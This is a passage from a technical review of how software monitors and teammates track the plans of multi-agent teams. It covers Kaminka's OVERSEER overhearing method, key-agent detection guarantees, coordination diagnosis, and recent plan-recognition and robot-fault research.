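| Use of people's attention | High-value alerts; false and redundant alarms | Managing attention; controlling the cost of coordination |
| Fitting the person | Adaptivity | Modelling teammates' intentions; interpreting their signals |
| The plan | Monitoring specific to plan and situation | Negotiating goals; planning collaboratively |
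| Knowing a member's state | Reports and sensor data as inputs | A duty on each machine to reveal its status and intentions |
| Commitment to the team | Commitments recorded in the plan | The Basic Compact |
| Predictability and directability | Not on the list | A challenge each |
| Data rates, timing and adversaries | Reactivity and several of the seven general issues | Not on the list |

The lists overlap most on attention. Klein and colleagues warn that a fixed alarm threshold will usually trip too early or too late because it doesn't adjust to context. Wilkins and colleagues also use thresholds, but the user or the plan can change them, which partly addresses this problem.

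The differences arise mainly because Wilkins and colleagues build a separate program to watch the members, while Klein and colleagues want each machine to be a better teammate. Wilkins and colleagues deliberately leave to other research the question of how a person should direct the members. Klein and colleagues' example of ice on an aircraft's wing shows why a separate monitor may not be enough. The automation can compensate for the uneven lift without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the pilots then have to take over late and unprepared. Until then, the aircraft may be on course and on schedule, so a monitor that only compared its position with the plan would detect no problem. The machine has to signal how much it is correcting to stay on the plan.

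Better teammates would not remove the need for a monitor, though. A broken machine may send nothing, as the crashed scout did, and 50 well-designed members that each report a real problem in the same minute can still overwhelm the overseer. Klein and colleagues say little about handling so many reports at once. They also base their list on reasoning, earlier research and examples, and do not measure how much each challenge matters.

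They do warn that people may miss an alert the system has already delivered. During an army exercise they observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a staff member had seen it, and phoned to make sure. The design of Wilkins and colleagues' assistant relies on users knowing what is in its recent messages. The water laboratory's dead pager also suggests that this assumption is sometimes false.

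The two lists differ on adaptivity. Klein and colleagues point out that a more adaptive machine may be harder to predict, and people may then be reluctant to adapt to it in turn. Suppose a monitor holds back minor alerts whenever it estimates that the overseer is busy. A quiet screen could then mean that all is well or that the monitor has withheld minor alerts, and the overseer cannot tell which. Letting the overseer set the rules in advance, as Wilkins and colleagues largely do, gives up some adaptation but makes a quiet screen easier to interpret.

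## How can a monitor find out what the members are doing?

In report-based monitoring, each member sends its state to the monitor at regular intervals or whenever the state changes. Wilkins and colleagues relied on such reports for both the battalion and the robots. The alternative is plan recognition, in which the monitor infers an agent's plan from its visible actions. When a team is scattered across several sites, the only visible actions may be the messages that members send one another. Kaminka and colleagues built a monitor, OVERSEER, that observes only these messages, a method they call overhearing.

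### The case against reports

Kaminka and colleagues have four objections to reports, and the most important to them is that somebody has to modify the members to send them. Each program in their evacuation team had a proxy, a second program that handled its coordination. But the proxies came in several types and ran at different sites, and no central server controlled them, so there was no single place to add a reporting function.

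The information a monitor needs also changes with its task. An overseer tracking the helicopters needs different reports than one investigating why the route planner is slow. Each new question could require another round of changes at every site.

Their next most important objection was the bandwidth and computation that reports would require. In a 15-minute run with 11 agents, regular reports would have taken about 50,000 messages, or 55 a second, and nearly twice as many with 20 agents. Reporting only the start and end of each plan would have taken about 2,000 messages. In normal work the agents exchanged about 100, or one every nine seconds.

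This objection is much stronger against regular reports than against reports of changes. Two thousand messages in 15 minutes is about two a second, and the army's execution assistant handled about eight events a second. A monitor of that period could therefore have handled that volume, though the network might still have struggled.

Finally, reports require reliable and secure communication. If a member reports only changes and one report goes missing, the monitor's record of that member stays wrong until the next change. Regular reports correct the error quickly, but they require the most communication.

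There were only 100 routine messages because the proxies used Tambe's teamwork model. The model builds on the theory of joint commitments, but proxies using it weigh the burden of sending a message against the harm of miscoordination and leave out many announcements. A monitor therefore overhears few messages, but they tend to come at moments that matter to the team.

### How OVERSEER works

OVERSEER starts with two descriptions of the team. The plan hierarchy divides the mission into about 40 team plans and specifies which plans can follow which. Evacuating the civilians, for example, includes processing orders, flying a route and manoeuvring at the landing zone. The team hierarchy divides the task force into subteams, including one that transports people and one that escorts the transports. Each plan is labelled with the team or subteam that should execute it. Both hierarchies came from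 the program the operators had already written to make the agents work together.

An overheard message identifies its sender, the team it is for, and a plan the team should start or end. In one logged message, the agent that took the commander's instructions told the whole team to stop working out how many helicopters it had, because the number was now known.

For each plan, OVERSEER keeps a probability that the plan is under way, which Kaminka and colleagues call a belief. It keeps a separate probability that the plan has ended but the next one has not begun. It updates both probabilities at every time step, whether or not a message arrives.

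When there is no message, the update depends on how long plans usually take. OVERSEER assumes that a plan with an average duration of *d* seconds has a probability of 1 − *e*^(−1/*d*) of ending in the next second. For a plan that averages a minute, this is about 1.7%, however long the plan has already been running. This assumption is unrealistic for a flight, which is more likely to end soon if it began a while ago, but it lets OVERSEER calculate its next set of beliefs from the current one without storing the history.

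Some of the belief that leaves a finished plan then moves on to the plans that could follow it. The amount depends on two numbers for each possible move from a plan *W* to a plan *X*. One, π, is the probability that *X* comes next once *W* has ended. The other, μ, is the probability that the move produces a message. If no message arrives, the belief that moves from *W* to *X* is

(belief that *W* has just ended) × π × (1 − μ).

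When a message does arrive, OVERSEER treats it as certain. If only one place in the plan hierarchy fits the message, the belief there becomes 1. But a message may fit more than one place. The plan for landing troops appears twice in the evacuation, once for picking people up and once for dropping them off. OVERSEER then divides the belief between the candidates in proportion to the following sum over the plans *W* that could have come before each of them:

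Σ (belief that *W* has ended) × π × μ.

The first version of OVERSEER monitored each member separately, and it was right less than 4% of the time. Many members rarely sent messages, so it had to rely on how long each activity took on average, but the actual times varied widely. Flights took between 15 seconds and almost two minutes, and when the route planner crashed, the other agents waited a long time for an answer before giving up.

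Kaminka and colleagues improved on this by treating a message as evidence about its receivers as well as its sender. A member announces a new plan to its subteam so that the others will start it too. If the team is coherent, a monitor can infer the state of the whole subteam from one announcement.

OVERSEER could also draw conclusions from messages that had not arrived. Before each flight, the team asked an information agent about threats along the route, and the agent replied. Until the reply appeared, OVERSEER could infer that the information agent had not reached that step and, by coherence, that the team had not set off on a new route. It is often impossible to predict which member will send the next message. For instance, nobody can know in advance which helicopter will reach the civilians first, but it is safe to predict that one of them will and that it will announce their location.

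OVERSEER learned which moves produce messages by recording the announcements in one run, and it predicted the same ones in later runs. This considerably reduced the number of states it had to consider.

The last component is the YOYO\* algorithm, which keeps one plan hierarchy for the whole team instead of a copy for each member. It estimates what a team or subteam is doing, and μ becomes the probability that at least one member announces a move. With *M* plans and *N* members, separate copies need storage that grows with *M* × *N*, whereas YOYO\* needs roughly *M* + *N*. For 40 plans and 20 members, that is about 60 entries instead of 800. YOYO\* needs less storage because it leaves out the vast majority of joint states, those in which members disagree, so it cannot represent one transport helicopter landing while another in the same subteam flies on.

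### One message, worked through

A single message can change a monitor's beliefs about every member of the team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the whole team has just announced that it is flying the route. The flight takes a minute on average, and members announce their arrival at the landing zone only half the time. Thirty seconds pass without a message, and then one transport helicopter announces that it has begun transport operations.

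| Belief that the team or subteam is | At the start | After 30 seconds of silence | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the route | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Finished with the route, not yet on the next plan | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Carrying out landing-zone manoeuvres | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Transport subteam: transport operations | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Escort subteam: escort operations | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

After 30 seconds, the probability that the flight has ended is about 0.4. OVERSEER assigns half of this to the landing zone and holds the other half until there is an announcement. It then gives each subteam the full 0.2 for the landing zone, because transport and escort happen at the same time. For a single helicopter that could do either job, OVERSEER would have split the 0.2 between the two jobs.

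When the message arrives, OVERSEER looks up the sender and sets the belief in transport operations to 1. It then moves up the plan hierarchy to the landing-zone manoeuvres, which include transport operations, and sets the belief in those to 1 as well. Both subteams carry out these manoeuvres together, so OVERSEER moves back down to the escorts and raises the belief for them in proportion, from 0.2 out of 0.2 to 1 out of 1. This movement up and down gave YOYO\* its name. OVERSEER now has a definite estimate of what the escorts are doing, although they have sent nothing.

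If members always announced their arrival, the silence would have been more informative, and the belief in the landing-zone manoeuvres would have stayed at zero until a message came. If they announced it 90% of the time, the belief would have risen to only about 0.04.

### How accurate was OVERSEER?

Kaminka and colleagues tested OVERSEER on ten runs of 10 to 20 minutes each. At 22 to 45 points in each run, they compared the state it rated most likely with what the agents were doing. With all the techniques combined, average accuracy was 84%, ranging from 72% to 97% across runs.

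Coherence alone raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points over separate tracking, even though OVERSEER chose at random among the remaining coherent states. Adding the expected messages usually helped more than adding the average durations. The messages often left only one or two candidates, so a random choice was likely to be right, whereas with the durations OVERSEER had to rank 10 to 20. Using all three was better in every run than using coherence with only one of the others.

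The expected messages worked less well in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding. OVERSEER had learned from a successful run which messages to expect, and a team recovering from a failure sends different ones. This weakness matters because an overseer most needs accurate information when something has gone wrong. Learning from failed runs as well might help, but rare failures provide few examples.

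Kaminka and colleagues tested what happens when the monitor misses messages by hiding a random 10% of them from OVERSEER in three of the runs, repeating each trial three times. Accuracy barely changed in the run where it was originally lowest, fell by less than 8% in the best run, and fell by slightly more than 10% in one of the runs with crashes.

These results are encouraging, but the test was lenient in two ways. The researchers tuned OVERSEER to the exact rate of message loss, which an operator would have to estimate. The messages hidden from OVERSEER also reached the helicopters, so the team coordinated as well as before. On a bad network, the members would lose messages too, and this would lead some of them into the disagreements that YOYO\* cannot represent.

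The researchers also compared OVERSEER with people on the same three runs. Five novices received printed books of the messages, both hierarchies and the average durations, and had unlimited time. Their average accuracy was about 60% overall and at most 70% in any run. The one expert was Kaminka, the paper's first author. OVERSEER was more accurate than the expert in two runs and much less accurate in the third.

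The claim that OVERSEER matches human experts is fairly weak because it rests on only one expert. That expert, Kaminka, had helped to build the system and already had experience with these runs, so the expert's score should have been hard to beat. The comparison with novices is less even than it looks, because the materials Kaminka and colleagues list for them do not include the learned rules about which moves produce messages. Still, the novices' scores show that the task is hard even for someone who has the plan and unlimited time.

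At 84% accuracy, OVERSEER was wrong about one time in six. That may be good enough for a display that gives an operator a general idea of progress. But a program that raised an alert whenever an estimate differed from the plan would probably raise many false alarms.

### When are reports enough?

Wilkins and colleagues discuss the four objections but used reports anyway, because their members were easy to equip, their network had capacity to spare, and the person in charge could allow for missing reports. The existing reports were also enough for the monitoring they wanted, and any computer on the network could take over as a server if another failed.

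This is a convincing defence of reports in their two domains, but it leaves the second objection mostly unanswered. They acknowledge that adding functions could change what members need to report. For example, the army assistant would have needed casualty reports to detect that a unit had lost too many soldiers to go on, and a tired platoon leader might have had to write them.

Silence is a reason to investigate when a member normally reports at regular intervals, but it is normal for a team that is being overheard. To a monitor that is overhearing, a program that crashes during a long, quiet step looks the same as one that is busy. OVERSEER can notice a missing message only once it is due. With the scout that crashed into a hillside, regular reports would have revealed the problem much sooner.

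Reports therefore seem the better choice wherever members can send them easily, and overhearing is most useful for members that nobody can modify. A mixed team may well have both kinds of member. In an office, for instance, a monitor could use reports for the agents and overhearing for the people.

Wilkins and colleagues point out that their methods for limiting alerts would work with either source. They also say that their approach provides less automated support than that of Kaminka and colleagues and leaves more for the person to judge.

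### What if a message is false or the plan is wrong?

Kaminka and colleagues assume that members are truthful, because their messages are for teammates, and that nobody tries to deceive the monitor or encrypts messages to hide them from it. These assumptions are reasonable when the same operator runs the team and the monitor. They also allow OVERSEER to set a belief to 1 after a single message.

Kaminka and colleagues accept that the monitor will fail along with the team if a member accidentally sends a wrong message or the agents' clocks disagree. Coherence can make such an error worse. In the worked example, one announcement settled the monitor's beliefs about both subteams, and it would have settled them just as firmly if the helicopter had announced the wrong plan.

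A truthful message also shows only which plan a member is following, not whether the plan is working. For example, a helicopter can correctly announce that it has started transport operations at a landing zone where there is nobody to transport.

Overhearing also depends on a correct library of plans. OVERSEER met this condition easily because its library was the program that coordinated the agents. The library needed only the names of the main steps, so the agents could carry them out in any way. People who improvise are harder to monitor, because if they invent a step that is not in the library, OVERSEER cannot represent it and will assign their behaviour to some other plan.

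Reports depend much less on a library, but they rely just as much on truthfulness. It is an open question how far language-model agents' accounts of their own work can be trusted.

### Plan recognition in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has relaxed several of OVERSEER's assumptions, though usually one at a time and in small, simulated tasks. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) deals with teammates who are pursuing different plans, a case that the assumption of coherence rules out. The program watches a person and a robot on a shared task and infers from their movements where each is heading. If their intentions are likely to harm the team's performance more than an interruption would, it pauses the task and suggests a better plan.

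In one task, the pair had to carry three boxes to a truck, and each box was too heavy for one of them. In the other, a police car and a fire truck rescued seven flood victims and had to repair a bridge together to reach four of them. The two teammates saw only part of the scene and could not communicate. The program learned how people behave from 160 recorded attempts at each task, so it did not need a handwritten plan library. Participants had marked where they were going, but the program used only 30% of those marks for training.

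Seo and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 30 people in each group. Teams with the program scored 90.8 on the box task, compared with 78.6 without it, and rescued 6.1 victims instead of 5.3. The program interrupted about four times per attempt in the first task and twice in the second. This is good evidence that such a system can help a team, which Kaminka and colleagues did not test. But the program could see the whole scene and recommended the best plan it could find, so some of the benefit may have come from this extra information and not from detecting the disagreement.

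OVERSEER also had to know in advance who belonged to which subteam. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) removed this requirement. Its program watches four agents stacking blocks and infers both which agents are working together and what each pair is trying to build. There are about 7.15 million combinations (6 × 1,092²), because there are six ways to assign the agents to two labelled pairs and 1,092 possible goals for each pair.

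The program first learns how agents act when they have a given teammate and goal. It then scores each pairing and goal by how probable the observed actions would be if that pairing and goal were correct. The score of a full combination is the sum of its two pairs' scores. The program can therefore calculate the best total any combination in a group could reach, and discard the whole group if that total is too low. At the last step it built only 10 full combinations. It ran 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as a version that built them all, and gave the same answers.

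Those answers were correct in every test condition by the end, but their timing limits their use for monitoring. The program identified the pairs after 1.6 steps on average but needed 6.4 to 7.2 steps to identify the goals, in tasks that lasted 7.0 to 8.4 steps. An overseer would have learned the goal when the work was nearly done. Thomas and colleagues also ran only five trials at each level of random error, gave each pair its own blocks, and let the program see every action.

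Incomplete observation is still easier to handle for one agent than for a team. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes an observer that chooses where to look for a single moving agent and updates its beliefs even when it sees nothing there. OVERSEER uses missing messages in a similar way. In every configuration tested, the method was more accurate than one that learned only from sightings.

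A monitor can also do without a specialised plan library by using a language model, which already contains a good deal of general knowledge about tasks. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of a task, a list of possible goals and some of one agent's actions. They compared the models with a conventional program that counts how many of the steps necessary for each goal the agent has taken. The table gives the share of problems in which each system's highest-ranked goals included the true one.

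| System | 10% of actions visible | All actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, did well with few actions visible, partly because it named more goals. On average, it rated almost five of about 14 possible goals as equally likely favourites, while the conventional program gave 1.3. GPT-4o barely improved with more evidence, which suggests that it relied on what agents usually want instead of on what the observed agent was doing. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may well do better. Gusmão and colleagues also excluded cases in which some of the observed actions were wrong, so the tests share OVERSEER's assumption that none are.

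Overhearing people is a different problem, because people don't label the start and end of each plan when they talk. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025) write in *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* that natural team communication "isn't oriented toward AI systems". Pynadath was also one of OVERSEER's designers.

In *TRIBE*, a larger follow-up, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) analysed 222 attempts at a simulated rescue by 111 teams of three people. Their program finds recurring topics in what the team members say and sorts the attempts into eight groups with similar conversations, without using a plan library. From the first 10% of a transcript, it predicted the attempt's final group correctly 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. Accuracy rose to 76% with 30% of the transcript and 90% with half.

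The 90% is less impressive than it sounds because the final group depends on the whole transcript, and the program had already seen half of it. The groups are also only loosely related to success. They explained about 19% of the variation in scores in the rescue task, or 25% after the researchers improved the method, and 44% in a bomb-disposal task. An overseer could learn from this type of monitor that a team may be struggling, but not which step it has reached or who has misunderstood the plan. The researchers also asked the language model Llama 3.3 70B to find useful patterns in the conversations. It failed, but they note that stronger models might succeed.

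In current research, "overhearing" often means something closer to an assistant than a monitor. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys language-model agents that listen to people's conversations and offer help without being asked, and traces the term to early work on teams of software agents. Such an agent has to infer what people want without questioning them. Constant listening also raises serious privacy concerns, which OVERSEER avoided by listening only to software.

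An experiment with language-model agents supports using direct information about members when it is available. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) used four models to control a simulated person and a robot in 1,000 household tasks. All four models wasted less effort when the two agents could see what each other was doing while in the same room. When the agents instead had to predict their partner's next action, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons.

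These agents were teammates, and a separate monitor would not have to carry boxes while making its predictions. The prediction instructions also included extra text about the partner's abilities, which could have distracted the agents. But the predictions were often poor. Even with complete knowledge of the house and its objects, the two Llama models were wrong about the type of their partner's next action more than half the time.

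## Should one central monitor watch everyone, or should members watch one another?

Whether a monitor reads reports or overhears messages, it cannot follow every member closely all the time. Having members watch one another doesn't solve this, because 20 members who each watch the other 19 have 380 pairs to follow. Kaminka and Tambe use the term "monitoring selectivity problem" for the question of how much watching is enough, and they study it only for detecting relationship failures. Their simulated helicopter pilots could not report constantly because they were flying in hostile territory and their radios sometimes broke.

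Some researchers favour having members watch one another. Under certain conditions, such a team detects every disagreement about the plan and raises no false alarms, which a central monitor cannot guarantee. Later work found, however, that working out why members disagree takes fewer messages when one member does it for the whole team.

### Comparing expected and actual relationships

Kaminka and Tambe call their method socially attentive monitoring because it checks the relationships between members rather than each member's progress. It starts with a set of relationships that should hold, including agreement on the team plan, flying formations, similarities between members with the same role, and rules that two members must not do the same thing at once. A plan-recognition program lists the plans that fit each member's visible behaviour. Another component checks these plans against the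 expected relationships and treats any mismatch as a possible failure, and a final component looks for the cause.

The comparison starts at the top of the plan hierarchy. All the pilots have the same mission, so they agree at that level. The next level contains plans that the whole team should carry out together, such as flying the route or waiting at the waypoint, so a difference between pilots there is a failure. Below that, each pilot chooses its own manoeuvres, so the comparison stops.

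Other relationships between teammates can reveal some failures that comparing team plans misses. In one run, one of three pilots failed to process its mission statement and hovered over the base while the other two flew off. All three had selected the same team plan, so comparing plans would not have revealed the failure. The pilot detected it by comparing its own flying with that of a teammate in the same role. This check is less reliable than comparing plans because two members with the same role may have good reasons to act differently. Designers also have to work out what counts as similar behavior for each new task.

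### What can a central monitor guarantee?

A detection method is sound if it raises no false alarms, and complete if it misses no failures.

Achieving both is hard because behaviour is ambiguous. The scout, for example, flies ahead under two different plans. A monitor has to choose one interpretation of what the whole team is doing. Kaminka and Tambe rank the interpretations by dividing the number of members by the number of different plans among them. For three pilots, the score is 3 if they share a plan, 1.5 if they are split between two plans, and 1 if each has a different one.

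A monitor that always chooses the highest-scoring interpretation reports a disagreement only when no interpretation with full agreement fits what it has observed. Its detection is sound, meaning it raises no false alarms, because if the members do share a plan, that interpretation is among the candidates and has the top score. However, the monitor misses any disagreement when its observations also fit full agreement.

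Choosing the lowest score has the opposite effect. If two members are following different plans, the true interpretation is again among the candidates, so the monitor chooses either that one or one with at least as much disagreement, and reports a failure in both cases. Its detection is therefore complete, but it raises a false alarm whenever members agree and their behavior would also fit disagreement.

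Kaminka and Tambe tested both rules in ModSAF, the battlefield simulator in which their pilots flew. In the test mission, three pilots should switch from flying the route to waiting when they detect a waypoint. Each pilot may or may not detect it, so there are eight cases. The table shows the results when one attacker monitored the team with each rule, and when the scout monitored it with the first rule.

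| Who misses the waypoint | Real disagreement? | Attacker assumes agreement | Attacker assumes disagreement | Scout assumes agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| One attacker, with or without the scout (four cases) | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Both attackers | Yes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Only the scout | Yes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
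| All three | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

(The false alarm in the last row would have been a lucky one, since the team has still missed its waypoint.)

A better way of scoring agreement would not solve the problem. If a teammate behaves the same way under two plans, the monitor has the same candidate plans to consider whether or not the teammate shares the monitor's plan. A fixed rule based only on agreement gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

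The monitor can reduce the damage by applying both rules. When they agree, their answer is correct, so the monitor only has to check (for instance, by radio) when they differ. An attacker using both rules had to check only four of eight cases, while one that always assumed disagreement would have had to check all eight.

### Key agents

The scout did better than the attacker with the same simple rule because it could see teammates whose behavior should differ between the two plans. When both attackers miss the waypoint, they see the scout flying ahead but cannot tell that it has changed plan, because it flies under both plans. The scout knows that it is now on the waiting plan, under which the attackers should have landed, and it can see that they are still flying.

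The scout's program can detect a disagreement without correctly identifying what the attackers are doing instead. In another test, the scout called for the attackers to join it, but they never got the message and kept waiting on the ground. The program wrongly inferred that they were obeying an order to halt, but it still detected the disagreement because neither waiting nor halting matched the scout's own plan.

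The table shows what the pilots visibly do under each of their four plans.

| Plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Fly |
| Wait at the waypoint | Land | Fly |
| Halt on orders | Land | Land |
| Join the scout | Fly | Land |

A key agent for two plans is a member whose behaviour under one plan cannot be mistaken for its behaviour under the other. The attackers distinguish flying the route from waiting at the waypoint, and the scout distinguishes waiting from halting. Every pair of plans has a key agent because any two rows of the table differ in at least one column.

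Kaminka and Tambe prove that this is enough for sound and complete detection if every member watches the key agents and assumes agreement wherever it can. Suppose that some members are following plan A and others plan B. If a key agent for those two plans is following A, everyone on B can see that its behaviour does not fit B. If it is following B, everyone on A can see the mismatch. If it is following some other plan, its behaviour cannot fit both A and B, so the members on at least one side notice. At least one member therefore detects any disagreement, and nobody raises a false alarm, because each member assumes agreement wherever it can. The member that notices may not be the one that has gone wrong, but it can alert the others.

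The guarantee has several conditions. If a pair of plans has no key agent, two members can follow one each while both believe they agree. Designers can search for such pairs in advance and have members announce their plan at those points. Members must also be able to see the key agents, or at least receive messages from them. Otherwise they will miss failures.

The members' models must be complete too, meaning that a teammate's true plan is always among the candidates. If it isn't, even the protection against false alarms is lost, because the correct interpretation may not be among them. Finally, the proof covers only teams whose members all share the same team plans, which excludes a team like the battalion, whose companies have separate missions.

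Watching only key agents saves less effort than it seems to. Each of the three pilots is a key agent for some pair of plans, so over the whole mission each pilot has to watch both of the others. For this team, the benefit is a simpler method with a stronger guarantee.

In the mission where the scout calls the attackers forward, any pilot could detect all three possible disagreements alone. The experiments therefore agree with the proofs, but they cover only 13 cases with three pilots and cannot show how often other teams would meet the conditions.

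The result also depends on whether members are supposed to act alike or differently. Some helicopters must not shoot at the same time, so it is a failure when they do. The two rules then swap properties. Assuming agreement misses no failures, and assuming disagreement raises no false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe did not find an equivalent key-agent result for this case.

### When members cannot see one another

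Members of a large team often cannot see all the key agents. In *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (2002), Kaminka and Bowling prove that a weaker condition is enough. For each pair of plans, the key agents must all watch one another, but any other member following one of the two plans needs to watch only one of those key agents.

This condition is still hard to meet. In thousands of situations from simulated soccer, where a player can typically see two or three teammates, it held only about 5% of the time. Kaminka and Bowling suspected that each key agent needed to watch, or be visible to, just one other. That weaker condition held in more than 70% of the situations, but they had not proved that it was enough.

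Any member becomes a key agent when it reports its plan, because the report removes the ambiguity. A team can therefore send messages only when watching is not enough.

A soccer experiment by Kaminka and Tambe suggests that good observation can also replace some messages. They measured how long groups of players took to agree again after one of them changed plan, in games of 6,000 time steps. The goalkeepers' group in their 1997 team took an average of 33 steps without messages and 6 with them. In the 1998 team, whose players were better at observing the field, the same group took 13 steps without messages and 4 with them. Losing communication significantly worsened the 1997 team's scores but not the 1998 team's.

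Monitoring large teams also requires fast computation. Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, represents only states in which the members agree, like the related YOYO\* method in OVERSEER, but it reports a disagreement when none of these states fits the observations. With 3,000 simulated members, YOYO took less than half a second, while the earlier method took 400 to 650 seconds in most test settings. However, YOYO cannot identify which members disagree.

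### One assistant for each command level

In the army design of Wilkins and colleagues, the battalion, company and platoon assistants all use the same network of position reports and sensor sightings. An assistant that detects a threat doesn't have to report it up the chain of command, because the superior's assistant has the same data and should already have raised a similar alert.

In one simulated battle, a platoon strayed outside its planned boundary at 8:05 and came close to another friendly platoon. The battalion's and the company's software assistants, running on different computers, both warned of the risk of friendly fire. The company's assistant had reported seven minutes earlier that the platoon was a kilometre off its route. Only the battalion's assistant reported that enemy forces had reached a decision point, because only the battalion's plan included a response. In the last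 90 minutes, the battalion's assistant gave 73 alerts, the company's gave 36 and one platoon's gave seven.

Wilkins and colleagues argue from the structure of their system that it should tolerate broken links well. An assistant cut off from all the others keeps most of its functions as long as one computer on the network can still send it position reports. It would lose messages from other assistants, such as confirmation that a unit has started its mission. Their evaluation measured the quality and speed of alerts, not how well the system tolerates broken links.

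They credit experiments by Kaminka and Tambe with showing that distributed monitoring works better than centralised monitoring. But the pilots' design and the army's protect against different problems. The pilots benefit from different viewpoints, and each is certain of its own plan. The army's assistants share their data, so having several copies protects against a broken computer or link, but a wrong position report could mislead all of them.

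### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Members need to know why they disagree before they can resolve the disagreement. Kaminka and Tambe's pilots infer the cause from the conditions that start and end each plan. For example, an attacker that has missed the waypoint sees its teammate land and infers that the teammate has begun the waiting plan. Since that plan starts only when a pilot detects the waypoint, the attacker can conclude that its teammate has detected it. It can then accept this or raise it with the teammate. The method fails if the pilot misidentifies its teammate's plan. The scout that mistook the waiting attackers for halted ones correctly detected a failure but got the reason wrong.

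*On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2007) describes four robots carrying a table. One puts its end down because its sensors indicate that the team has arrived, while the other three keep holding the table up. The robots can easily detect the disagreement, but to find its cause they have to compare their conclusions about where they are.

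Kalech and Kaminka tested six ways of diagnosing disagreements between team members on thousands of failures. Having one member collect and compare the others' beliefs greatly reduced the number of messages. For detecting disagreements, however, spreading the work among members reduced communication. This is probably because members can often detect a disagreement just by watching one another, but diagnosing it requires them to report their beliefs, and reporting to one member takes fewer messages than reporting to everyone. Members can also send fewer messages by inferring what others believe, but this takes more computing time.

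Kalech and Kaminka's *Diagnosing a Team of Agents* (2005) describes a shortcut for large teams. The diagnosing member asks everyone which plan they are following, groups them by role and plan, and then asks one representative of each group for the reasons. In tests with up to 150 simulated pilots, this kept the number of messages and the computing time manageable. The method assumes that members with the same role and plan also have the same reasons. They expect exceptions to be very rare, but that seems less safe to assume about people. For example, two engineers may both stop a test, one because of a leak and the other because the shift is over.

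The survey *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* notes that central diagnosis can use a lot of resources and that the diagnosing agent may itself fail. *Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures Using Distributed CSP Algorithms* (Kalech, Kaminka and colleagues, 2006) instead divides the work among the robots. The problem is hard with either approach. *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2005) proves that it is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as teams grow.

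### Robot teams in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on robot teams deals with robots that break down rather than robots that follow different plans, but the choice between watching and relying on reports is the same. *Bugs with Features* (2025) studies robots that move as a group, where one of the most severe failures is a robot that stops for good while its neighbours still treat it as healthy. Its reports may not help, because a robot that cannot move may keep broadcasting. So the other robots use their cameras to judge whether a neighbour is moving more slowly than it should.

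A robot's movements can also reveal information it cannot send. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), robots follow targets through areas with hidden danger zones that disable their sensors or radios. In one scenario, a robot watched how an affected teammate moved, estimated the zone's position and size, and shared the estimate with a third robot so they could avoid the zone.

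*Federated fault diagnosis method for collaborative self-diagnosis and cross-robot peer diagnosis* presents another method, which compares the speed and direction of robots given identical instructions, much as the hovering pilot compared itself with a teammate. A fault that slowed every robot equally would be hard to detect this way.

Other systems still monitor each robot separately. The monitor in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tracks each robot's progress on its task, and the system considers the robots' health when assigning work. The monitor can detect that a fault is delaying a task but not which part has broken. It has not yet run on board the robots under limited communication, and it is not yet robust to several robots failing at once.

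Checking each robot separately can be enough if the robots don't depend on one another. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that collect training data. Its software checks whether each robot's control program is still running. When one robot lost the link to a motion sensor, it restarted and was collecting data again 13 minutes later, while the other robots kept working.

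### What if some members are people?

A designer can program a robot, or instruct a language-model agent, to watch particular teammates, but can only ask a person to do so. The key-agent guarantee assumes that every member watches. If one person doesn't, the effect depends on what that person was in a position to see. Suppose the scout at the waypoint is a person who never checks on the two software attackers. The attackers still detect four of the six possible disagreements. They miss the two in which they both follow one plan and the scout follows the other, because only the scout could have noticed those. If the inattentive person is one of the attackers instead, the software scout detects all six.

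Giving the person a monitoring program does not fully solve this. In the proofs, each pilot is certain of its own plan, whereas a device on a soldier's arm has the soldier's position but not the soldier's intentions. It therefore faces the same ambiguity as an outside monitor. Without more information, it must risk either false alarms or missed failures.

Asking the person for a short report at the right moment is probably better. If the human scout radios when starting the waiting plan, attackers still flying the route can detect the disagreement. If the attackers have landed and hear nothing, they have reason to ask whether the scout missed the waypoint. Reporting takes little of the scout's time, but the scout must remember to do it, and a forgotten report would cause a false alarm.

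Ensuring that the models are complete is harder, because people improvise steps that are not in the plan library. A program that mistakes such a step for part of a different plan would report a disagreement that doesn't exist, so the guarantee of no false alarms is least reliable for the members who improvise most.

People watch one another without being told to, but they can be too ready to assume agreement. Colleagues at NASA's water laboratory missed a failure because they gave the team the benefit of the doubt and assumed that the page had arrived. The attackers' monitoring rule can miss failures for the same reason.

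## How does an automated assistant compare events with the team's plan?

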